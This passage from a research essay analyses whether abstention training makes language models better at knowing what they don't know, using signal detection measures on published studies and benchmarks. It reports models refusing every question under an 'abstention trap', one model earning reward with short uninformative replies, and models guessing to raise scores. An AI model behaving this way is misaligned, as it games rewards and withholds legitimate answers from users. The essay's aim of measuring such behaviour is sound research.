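"Unknown" is also ambiguous in a logic problem because it can mean that the premises don't determine the answer. The models almost always attributed their abstentions to the problem rather than to themselves. Adding the option had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four answers, so the result may not apply to recalled facts.

### Decisions that contradict each other

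A model can abstain at the same rate at every threshold and still be following the rule. If it assigned nearly all its answers a less than 50% chance of being right, it would decline almost everything at 50%, 75% and 90% alike. With the extra line, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at all three thresholds. When forced to answer those questions, it was right 32% of the time, so it was too cautious, but most of its forced answers were wrong.

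The models' behavior without the extra line is harder to excuse. Moon asked each question five times, with thresholds from 50% to 99%, to check whether the models' decisions were consistent. On average, the models declined 13.5% of the questions at a lower threshold but answered them at a higher one, with a range of 1% to 40% depending on the version. Moon points out that the stated threshold might change a model's estimate, so some reversals may not be mistakes in applying the rule.

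To test that step more directly, Moon showed each model its own answer to a question, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at a 50% threshold and abstain at 90%. It should abstain at both thresholds if the probability is 20%, and answer at both if it is 95%.

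Moon's measure is therefore

responsiveness = D(60–85%) − D(20%, 40%, 95%)

where D is how much the probability of giving the answer falls when the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, averaged over the stated probabilities in the brackets. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability Moon supplied, so they may have discounted that probability rather than misapplied the rule. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, so a failure to apply the threshold is more likely in its case.

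The models had some ability to make the comparison. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, average responsiveness rose to 0.18. For the Tülu 3 versions, it rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found something similar using multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. According to Moon, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but less often than they needed to in order to maximize their score. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

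A model that can compare two numbers may not do so when it answers a question. In a smaller test with 20 questions, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 on Moon's measure. But when they answered questions with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

### Applying the threshold from outside

If a model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right and fails only to compare it with the threshold, a program could make the comparison instead. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its own answer was right, which gave a P(True) score. At a penalty of 3, answering whenever the raw score exceeded the threshold lost about 40 points per 100 questions. Moon therefore used graded answers to convert each score into the share of similarly scored answers that were right. The conversion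 for each question left out that question's own grade.

The table compares the program's decisions with those the models made themselves when the "I abstain" line was in place. Scores are points per 100 questions. All figures are averages over the 12 versions, so the scores can't be recalculated exactly from the other columns.

| Penalty per error | Model: answered / attempted accuracy | Model: score | Program: answered / attempted accuracy | Program: score |
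|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% / 82% | 5 | 46% / 71% | 18 |
| 3 | 9% / 84% | 3 | 17% / 82% | 5 |
| 9 | 8% / 81% | −5 | 4% / 89% | 1 |

The models chose well which questions to answer. They were right on more than 80% of the questions they attempted, but would have been right on only about 47% of all questions if forced to answer every one. When Moon compared their choices with P(True) at equal coverage, P(True) had no clear advantage. The models therefore seem to decide using a signal about as good as P(True), but with a strict cutoff that barely changes with the stated threshold. This is a failure of policy, and it lowered their scores by about 13 points per 100 questions when the penalty was 1.

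Better self-knowledge would raise scores more than the program did. A model that answered exactly the questions it would get right would score about 47 at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, the program closed less than a third of the gap between the models' own score and that score. With a penalty of 3, it gained about 2 points, which could be due to chance. So at higher penalties, most of the shortfall comes from the signal.

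The conversion also failed to carry over between kinds of question. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the program answered 29% of them at a threshold of 75% and scored below zero. It scored about 28 points per 100 questions lower than the models did with the "I abstain" line. Presumably the same P(True) score is less likely to mean a correct answer on obscure subjects than on common trivia. When Moon fitted the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious. This did less harm, and with a penalty of 1 the program still beat the models' own decisions.

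A developer would therefore need graded answers to the kinds of questions that users ask. In a separate test on OLMo 3, the score at an error penalty of 3 was slightly negative with 100 graded training questions and slightly positive with 200.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 to make the comparison itself. The training examples stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, and taught the model to answer only when the converted P(True) exceeded the threshold. The tuned model answered 31% of the test questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold not used in training. It had learned something about the two training prompts, but not the general rule of comparing P(True) with the stated threshold.

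A second version, trained on four thresholds and more examples, answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never contradicted itself. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold to 93%. The instruction had the same effect on the first version.

The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score at the unseen 75% threshold from −5 to about 9 points per 100 questions. This was a single run, but the failure on OLMo 3 may not be general.

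### Would the results hold for frontier models?

Moon's strongest results come from models with 3–8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the study had 32 billion. On a set of SimpleQA questions, the four fully trained small models scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, as the frontier models had. But none of the four declined detectably more questions at 90% than at 75%, whereas the frontier models generally did. So frontier models may apply a threshold imperfectly, while the small ones hardly apply it.

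A good score doesn't prove that a model follows the rule, either. OLMo 2 32B earned about 33 points per 100 questions with a penalty of 3, far more than any of the smaller models. Yet without the extra line it declined about as often at every threshold (40% of the questions at 50%, 36% at 75% and 37% at 90%), and that rate happened to suit a penalty of 3.

The results for the frontier models partly support the claim that a model adjusts its guessing to the scoring it expects. The results for the small open models are strong evidence against that claim, but not against the claim that training has made guessing a habit.

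Running Moon's probe on GPT-5 or Claude would help explain their negative scores. If the models followed the threshold when given a probability, the likely problem would be that their own estimates are wrong or that they don't use them. If they still didn't follow the threshold, better self-knowledge alone would not make them decline the right questions.

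## Does rewarding abstention improve self-knowledge or only make models answer less?

Telling a model in the prompt that wrong answers are penalised helps only as far as the model can apply the rule. Developers can instead reward abstention during training, and several teams have reduced errors this way. But a model can make fewer errors without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

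A model can make fewer errors by learning more facts, answering fewer questions, or choosing better which questions to answer. The invented models from earlier illustrate all three. Model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 wrong. If it learned enough facts to get 55 right, it would make 45 errors. If it instead declined half the questions at random, it would become Model B, with 30 errors but only 20 right answers. Model C also declines half, but it chooses well and makes only 15 errors. Because B and C answer the same number of questions, C's 15 fewer errors mean 15 more right answers.

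### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, separates choosing well from answering less. Let H be the share of the questions a model would get right that it chooses to answer, and F the share of the questions it would get wrong that it chooses to answer. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

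d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

The formulas assume that a model's confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their peaks. The criterion, c, is the position of the model's cutoff relative to the midpoint of the peaks. The model is cautious if c is positive and answers readily if c is negative.

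A model that declines at random keeps the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones, so its d′ is 0 however often it declines. Model C keeps 35 of 40 right answers and 15 of 60 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.2.

If the two curves have this shape, d′ also implies an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ turns a distance back into a share. The AUROC of 0.71 in Yona and colleagues' simulation corresponds to a d′ of 0.8, and an AUROC of 0.95 to a d′ of 2.3.

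A d′ calculated from a model's choices depends on both its internal signal and how it uses that signal. A model that ignores an excellent signal when deciding whether to answer has a d′ of 0, as does a model with no signal. A rise in d′ after training can therefore mean that the signal improved or that the model started to use it.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

These formulas can separate the two effects in the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Per 100 questions, the full figures were as follows:

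| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, free to abstain | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, free to abstain | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When allowed to abstain, GPT-5-mini kept 16.0 of its 21.8 right answers (73%) and 20.8 of its 76.7 wrong ones (27%). This gives a d′ of about 1.2, a c of almost 0 and an implied AUROC of about 0.81, which is within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published results. The 0.81 partly depends on assuming that confidence follows bell curves. Treating the choice to answer or abstain as a two-level confidence score would give only 0.73.

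In the same figures, GPT-5-mini made about 58 fewer errors by default than o4-mini made when told to answer. Greater knowledge accounts for at most 3 of the 58, since GPT-5-mini made 77 errors when told to answer and o4-mini made 79. If GPT-5-mini had declined questions at random until it answered only as many as it did by default, it would have made about 29 errors and given about 8 right answers. It actually made 21 errors and gave 16 right answers. Lower coverage therefore accounts for about 48 of the 58 avoided errors, and better-than-random selection for about 8. That selection also doubled the number of right answers compared with declining at random.

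The calculation uses aggregate rates rather than matched answers, so it assumes that GPT-5-mini would give the same answer to a question under both prompts, apart from declining. But a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If GPT-5-mini answered one question in every 100 correctly by default but wrongly when told to answer, and none changed the other way, the true d′ would be about 1.1.

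When allowed to abstain, o4-mini got slightly more questions right than when required to answer, so its H comes out at an impossible 102% and its d′ cannot be calculated. It declined too few questions for us to tell whether its self-knowledge was worse than GPT-5-mini's. It might have had an equally good signal but a much lower cutoff. To find out, researchers would have to measure o4-mini's confidence in its answers or get it to decline more often.

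### How much to pay for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. They set the reward for abstaining between −0.5 and 0.3 points.

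Answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, where p is the chance of being right, so it beats abstaining when p exceeds (1 + r)/2. The table gives this threshold and the percentage of questions that each trained model got right, got wrong and declined.

| Points for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
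| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A model with no self-knowledge would do best to answer everything when the threshold is below its average accuracy, and nothing when the threshold is above it. Granite came close to this. Its accuracy before training was 47%, and it switched from answering nearly everything to declining most questions as the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. At the 50% threshold, 15 of its 21 answers were correct, so it wasn't choosing which questions to answer entirely at random. At the highest reward for abstaining, it declined every question, which eliminated its errors but showed no self-knowledge.

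Qwen behaved differently and must have used some signal to choose which questions to answer. Its accuracy before training was 67.5%, higher than all four thresholds, so without self-knowledge it should never have abstained. But at the highest reward for abstaining, it declined 41% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose to 82%.

Training may not have improved that signal, though. Qwen already chose "I don't know" on 7% of the questions before training. Measured against its original accuracy when it had to answer, its d′ was about 0.9 before training and 1.0 afterwards, while its criterion, c, rose from about −1.4 to 0. Most of the change was therefore in the criterion.

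Even this comparison is rough, because the test set had only about 100 questions, which gives d′ a standard error of about 0.3. Jha and colleagues also don't report how accurate the trained model would be if it had to answer every question. The model trained with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining never abstained, so its accuracy of 61% could serve as an estimate. With that figure, d′ after training would be about 1.5 instead of 1.0. The published result is therefore consistent with either a large gain in self-knowledge or none, depending on how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

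Another experiment by Jha and colleagues reduced errors without any abstention. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Afterwards the model declined none of the problems, and its error rate fell from 50% to 34% because it solved more of them. To get abstentions, the team first had to fine-tune the model on examples containing "I don't know".

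### Why models end up refusing everything

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, describe an "abstention trap", in which a reward for abstaining can push a model into declining every question. They studied the reward used earlier in TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The training algorithm was GRPO, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, so a reply's effect on training depends on how its score compares with the others in its group.

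On hard questions, many groups contain only errors and abstentions. The abstentions always score above average, so training makes abstaining more likely. Groups that mix abstentions with right answers have the opposite effect, but Gao and colleagues found that these were less common early in training. The model therefore becomes more willing to abstain in general before it has had much chance to find the right answers. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all score the same and the model stops learning. In the worst case Gao and colleagues tested, with a batch size of 64, the model soon declined every question.

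Lowering the reward for abstaining would not remove this pressure. In a group with only errors and abstentions, abstentions have above-average reward whenever they are rewarded more than errors.

KARL's reward for abstaining depends on the group of replies sampled for each question. If any reply is right, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer and penalises abstentions as heavily as errors. If none is right, abstaining earns the full point. In the first of two training stages, half the questions instead use a plain accuracy reward. This scores errors and abstentions equally, so it doesn't push the model to abstain when every reply in the group is an error or an abstention. The second stage uses KARL's own reward for every question.

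Gao and colleagues trained two models on Natural Questions and compared KARL with their own rerun of TruthRL's reward. The table shows results per 100 test questions. The d′ and c values are estimates that assume the other trained models, if they had to answer, would get right what the accuracy-only model gets right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | | |
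| Llama, accuracy reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | | |
| Llama, TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | | |
| Qwen, accuracy reward | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 | | |
| Qwen, TruthRL's reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

After training with KARL, Llama answered more questions correctly than before, even though it declined seven times as many. Declining questions can't add correct answers, so the model must also have become better at answering. The accuracy reward increased the number of correct answers even more, including on biomedical questions outside the training set, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from facts in the training questions. Training may have helped the model retrieve facts it had already learned, or commit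 to its best answer.

By these estimates, KARL and TruthRL's reward produced about the same sensitivity (d′) on Natural Questions, and KARL's advantage came from a less cautious criterion. On the biomedical questions, KARL's estimated d′ was higher for Llama (1.7 against 1.4) but lower for Qwen (0.4 against 0.7). The biomedical estimates may be misleading because they rely on a stand-in for what each model would get right if it had to answer, which nobody measured. Overall, the results give no consistent sign that KARL made models better at telling what they know from what they don't.

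Gao and colleagues' own summary score, called Rely, can't settle the question because it can rise without any self-knowledge. They calculate it as

Rely = (1 − U) × (1 − F) + U × T

where U is the share of questions declined, T is the share answered correctly, and F here means the share of all questions answered wrongly. Model A, which always answers, scores 0.40. Model B, which declines half its questions at random, scores 0.45.

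In one of their variants, the first stage used only the accuracy reward, and the model stopped saying "I don't know" altogether. The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, and the final model never declined a question. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model still produces, so a model that never abstains may need examples of abstention first, as Granite did on mathematics.

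### Higher accuracy with hardly any abstention

A rise in attempted accuracy looks like better selection, but it can come from better answers. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Before training, the model's answers to the training problems were right 70% of the time, so by their simple test the break-even penalty was 2.34 points. They tried penalties on both sides of that value:

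| Penalty per error | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% in two runs |

In one run at the lowest penalty, the accuracy of the model's answers on the training problems rose from 71% to 79% within 40 steps. The model hardly ever abstained, so the gain can't have come from choosing which problems to answer, and the model must have become better at solving them. The same improvement explains why the model kept answering in the run with a penalty of 2.9. At first, answering earned less reward on average than abstaining, but within 40 steps the model was right more than 75% of the time, which was enough to make answering the better choice.

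In that run, the model was also somewhat selective about which problems it declined. It declined 11% of the held-out problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, but only 1% of the others. At the highest penalty, by contrast, the model declined even the problems that it had solved in all eight attempts, which it would have kept answering if it had used its chance of success on each problem. Like Granite, it seems to have adopted nearly the same policy for every question, based on whether answering earned more reward on average than declining.

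Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that rising accuracy during training may also explain an earlier result from reinforced hesitation, a 2025 method that penalises errors and lets the model abstain. By their account, models trained with one penalty abstained too much for a while and then recovered, but models trained with a harsher penalty declined every question. The method's developers interpreted the recovery as the model learning where to abstain. The model may instead have become accurate enough that answering once again earned more reward on average than abstaining.

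They also point out a limit that reinforced hesitation shares with TruthRL and behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, another method from 2025. Any threshold in these methods applies to the model's confidence, which nobody can observe directly, so a rise in abstention could mean that the model has become less confident or that it has raised its cutoff.

### A reward that treats abstaining as well as being right

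In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested what their models would answer if they couldn't abstain. They trained Qwen3-8B on requests people had made to chatbots. A second model compared each reply with web pages retrieved in advance. The reply earned 1 point if the pages contradicted nothing in it and 0 otherwise.

Under this reward, "I don't know" earns as much as a right answer because it contradicts nothing. In the terms used for stated penalties, the correctness threshold is 100%, so a model that maximised only this reward would answer only when certain. A second term in the training objective stops the model from declining everything by penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues made this term too weak, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative replies.

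They then tested the model on PopQA and GPQA, with a prompt that either allowed "I don't know" or required a best guess.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, free to abstain | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong, free to abstain | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Attempted accuracy | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Right when told to answer | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

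When the model had to answer, its accuracy barely changed, so it did not make fewer errors by learning new facts. Chen and colleagues would have stopped training if the model's score on any of their ten general tests, including these two, had fallen by more than 10%. This limit protected against a large loss of knowledge, but the actual changes were far smaller.

The abstentions were also selective. On PopQA, the trained model kept about 87% of the answers it would have got right and 34% of those it would have got wrong. This gives a d′ of about 1.6 and an implied AUROC of about 0.87. On GPQA, the d′ was about 1.2. The model was not trained on either set of questions, so it had not merely memorised which ones to decline.

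Chen and colleagues attribute the selective abstentions to better calibration of the model's uncertainty, but the figures don't show that its sensitivity improved. The original model declined only 8% of the PopQA questions and got slightly more right when free to abstain than when told to answer, so its d′, like o4-mini's, can't be calculated. A model that answered as readily as the original would lose fewer than 0.1 right answers per 100 questions by abstaining if its d′ were 1.6, and about 0.3 if its d′ were 1.0. The test can't detect a difference that small. The original model may have been just as able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but with a criterion so lax that this ability hardly affected its answers.

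Longer replies changed in the same way. When the model wrote biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. That is about 16 fewer false claims per biography. Cutting as many claims at random would have removed nearly 5 correct ones instead of 0.2. Here, too, it isn't known how well the original model could have identified its false claims.

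### A new generation with a laxer criterion

A model's criterion can also move in the opposite direction between releases. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing name or two contradictory records.

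The paired design suits signal detection theory, with H as the share of valid tasks that the agent carries out and F as the share of faulty ones on which it fails to abstain. Liu and colleagues' published rates give the following values:

| | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both tasks in a pair correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82% | 52% | 41% | 1.0 | −0.4 |
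| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 43% | 37% | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 70% | 50% | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 53% | 1.4 | −0.4 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro completed more of the valid tasks than its predecessor but abstained less often when it should have. Its sensitivity (d′) was almost unchanged, at 0.95 compared with 0.98, which is well within sampling error. Its criterion (c) fell by about 0.2, probably a real change. The newer model was therefore about as good at telling valid tasks from those it should abstain on, but more likely to act. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the criterion also fell, and sensitivity may have risen.

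Liu and colleagues' main score, the share of pairs with both tasks correct, depends on both sensitivity and c. If success on one task in a pair is independent of success on the other, a model with V4 Pro's sensitivity and a c of 0 would get about 47% of the pairs right. Moving the cutoff could therefore raise V4 Pro's score by about 10 percentage points without making the model better at recognising faulty tasks.

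An agent can fail a valid task because it lacks the skill, which lowers H for reasons unrelated to caution. The faults are in the instructions, tools or records, so these tasks don't test whether a model recognises gaps in its own memory. When the fault emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the problem had already appeared in a tool's output. These failures are closer to a failure of readout or policy than to a missing signal, although an agent can receive a warning without recognising what it means.

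### What a decisive experiment would need

Several of these studies show that trained models abstain selectively, but none of the studies that reward abstention compares discrimination before and after training. Fu and colleagues measured AUROC before and after their judgment training, but they measured it on a separate "yes" or "no" judgment, not on whether the model then declined to answer.

| | Accuracy with forced answers after training | Discrimination before and after | New kinds of question |
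|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues, main results | No | No | Yes |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, mathematics | Only approximately, from runs that rarely abstained | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for a separate judgment | Other trivia questions only |

In a decisive experiment, researchers would make the original model answer every question and record its confidence in each answer, from its output probabilities or a probe. They would then train the model with a reward for abstention and repeat the procedure on the same questions, including those the trained model had declined. They could then count gains in knowledge separately and calculate d′ from matched answers. They would need roughly 3,000 questions in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 in d′ between them.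 Using the same questions both times would reduce that number.

Researchers should also compare the trained model with the original at matched coverage. If the trained model declines 40% of the questions, they should discard the 40% of the original model's answers with the lowest confidence. If both models have the same factual knowledge but the trained model's answers are clearly more accurate than the original's remaining answers, training has either given the model a better signal of when it is right or taught it to use one that the confidence measure missed. Fitting new probes to both models could distinguish these explanations.

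A version of Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery would be a useful control. One group of models would receive rewards for correct answers. The other would receive the same rewards at random, as often as the original model is right on average. Both groups would have the same initial incentive to abstain, but only the first would get information about which questions it could answer. If both became equally selective, they would have to be relying on a signal the original model already had.

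Finally, the test should include questions for which the usual clues to difficulty, such as an obscure name, are misleading. A model trained on trivia might learn to decline whenever it sees an obscure name, which would improve its results on PopQA but wouldn't help it with obscure facts about famous people. Claude 3.5 Haiku made an error of this kind when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. Questions that pair famous names with little-known facts, and obscure names with facts the model has learned, would show whether it had learned more from training than to avoid unfamiliar names.

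## Have newer models learned more facts or learned their limits?

Yona and colleagues argue that released models have become more reliable at answering from memory mostly because they store more facts, not because they are more aware of which facts they lack. Results from two public tests, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, allow a partial check of this claim.

### What the two tests measure

OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), when GPT-4o and Claude each answered fewer than half of its questions correctly. Some of the reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filtered and corrected the set, leaving 1,000 questions for models to answer without search or other tools.

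SimpleQA's usual summary score, F1, combines accuracy with attempted accuracy:

F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + questions answered)

The invented Model A, which always guesses, has an F1 of 0.40. Model B, which declines at random, scores 0.27, and Model C, which declines selectively, scores 0.47. Declining at random therefore lowers F1, but a guess still raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.7 gains from any guess that is more than 35% likely to be right.

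The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped the easiest questions and has 3,000. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained on them. But Artificial Analysis found that across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so any such training doesn't seem to have distorted the results much.

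The test's "hallucination rate", as noted earlier, is a share only of the questions a model did not get right, which include partial answers and abstentions. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply:

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model with 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86% is wrong on 0.43 × 0.86, or 37%, of the questions.

This definition is easy to misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that a Grok model hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. Artificial Analysis lists 22% as a Grok model's hallucination rate, so the model must have hallucinated on a smaller share of all questions. The 4.2% in the headline seems to belong to a different model. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate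 of 11%, while the related Gemini 4 Argon got 48% right and had a rate of 4%. Voss's figures for Carbon, a 4.2% rate with at least 45% right, would mean that at most about 2% of its replies were wrong and at least 95% of its attempted answers were right. Artificial Analysis's figures give about 5% and 93%.

### Why no model reaches the ideal corner

Yona and colleagues compared models' accuracy on all SimpleQA Verified questions with their accuracy on the questions they attempted. The two scores are equal for a model that answers everything, and they were close for most frontier models. A model that withheld only wrong answers would raise its accuracy on attempted questions without lowering its overall accuracy, but the models that declined often got fewer questions right overall. No model answered nearly everything and was nearly always right. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that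 models cannot separate their errors from their knowledge well enough.

The empty corner is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model needs both knowledge and self-knowledge to reach it. A model that knew 55% of the answers and had perfect self-knowledge would be at the top of the plot but only about halfway across. A cautious model could also be further to the left because it knows less, rather than because it declined questions it could have answered correctly. To tell the difference, researchers need to know the same model's accuracy when it is forced to answer every question.

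In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, a cautious model, lost about a fifth of its right answers and avoided about 44% of its errors by declining questions at its default rate. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, this implies an AUROC of about 0.69 for this one model, which fits Yona and colleagues' interpretation.

### More facts first, then fewer guesses

Google's models show both kinds of improvement. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro then beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, but its hallucination rate was 88%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It answered far more questions correctly than its predecessor, but it was about as likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't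 have the right one. Google DeepMind (2025) also reported that the error rate fell by 35% between these two models on FACTS Parametric, another test of recall from memory. Yona and colleagues describe this pattern.

The next two models improved in a different way. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis and its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), all on the first version of the test. The figures are approximate rates per 100 questions, and "not answered" includes partial answers.

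| | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56 | 40 | 4 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 23 | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 87% |

From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by 18 and right answers by only 1. If Gemini 3 Pro had cut its errors that much by declining questions at random, it would have lost about 25 right answers. So the newer model improved by answering less, and it was selective about which questions it declined.

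It is much harder to say how selectively Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld answers, because the published results are consistent with very different estimates. If it would have got 57% right when forced to answer, about the share Gemini 3 Pro could answer correctly, the results imply an AUROC of about 0.90. If it had learned more facts and would have got 65% right, it must have withheld 10 right answers, and the implied AUROC falls to about 0.69. A closer comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini was possible only because Kalai and colleagues had also told both models to answer every question.

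A low hallucination rate proves even less by itself. In one set of results for the first version, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters.

### What other developers report

Not every developer has moved towards more abstention. In its system card, which describes safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, as on AA-Omniscience, the additional wrong answers slightly outnumbered the additional right ones. A lower confidence cutoff for answering could produce this change even if both models know the same facts and judge their own knowledge equally well.

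The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one test, which uses cases that users had flagged. These cases can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they over-represent errors that users noticed. A lower error rate on them could also come from either better knowledge or more caution.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions that call for longer answers. A program picks a random subject from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, his place of birth and his children. A reply gets 1 point for each correct fact, or 1 point in total if the model declines the whole question. It gets no points if the overview doesn't match the subject.

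Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get different scores. If neither knows anything about 30 of 100 subjects, a model that declines those questions gets 30 points, and one that invents overviews gets close to none. But the scoring still favours guessing within a reply. A reply with one true fact and two invented ones gets as many points as an abstention, and leaving out an unknown fact gets no more than guessing it. The automatic check of whether an overview matches its subject agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

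Robertson and colleagues report separate hallucination rates for replies that get the subject wrong and replies that get particular facts about it wrong. This helps distinguish a model that invents a career for someone it doesn't recognise from one that recognises the name but gets the details wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy.

### Do the newest results weaken the conjecture?

No current model separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so no model's results refute Yona and colleagues' conjecture outright. Gemini 4 Carbon's results are the hardest to reconcile with their practical claim that, at an AUROC of 0.70–0.85, removing most errors means losing many correct answers too. The table shows approximate results on version 1.1, and the Claude figures are partly calculated from published net scores.

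| | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |

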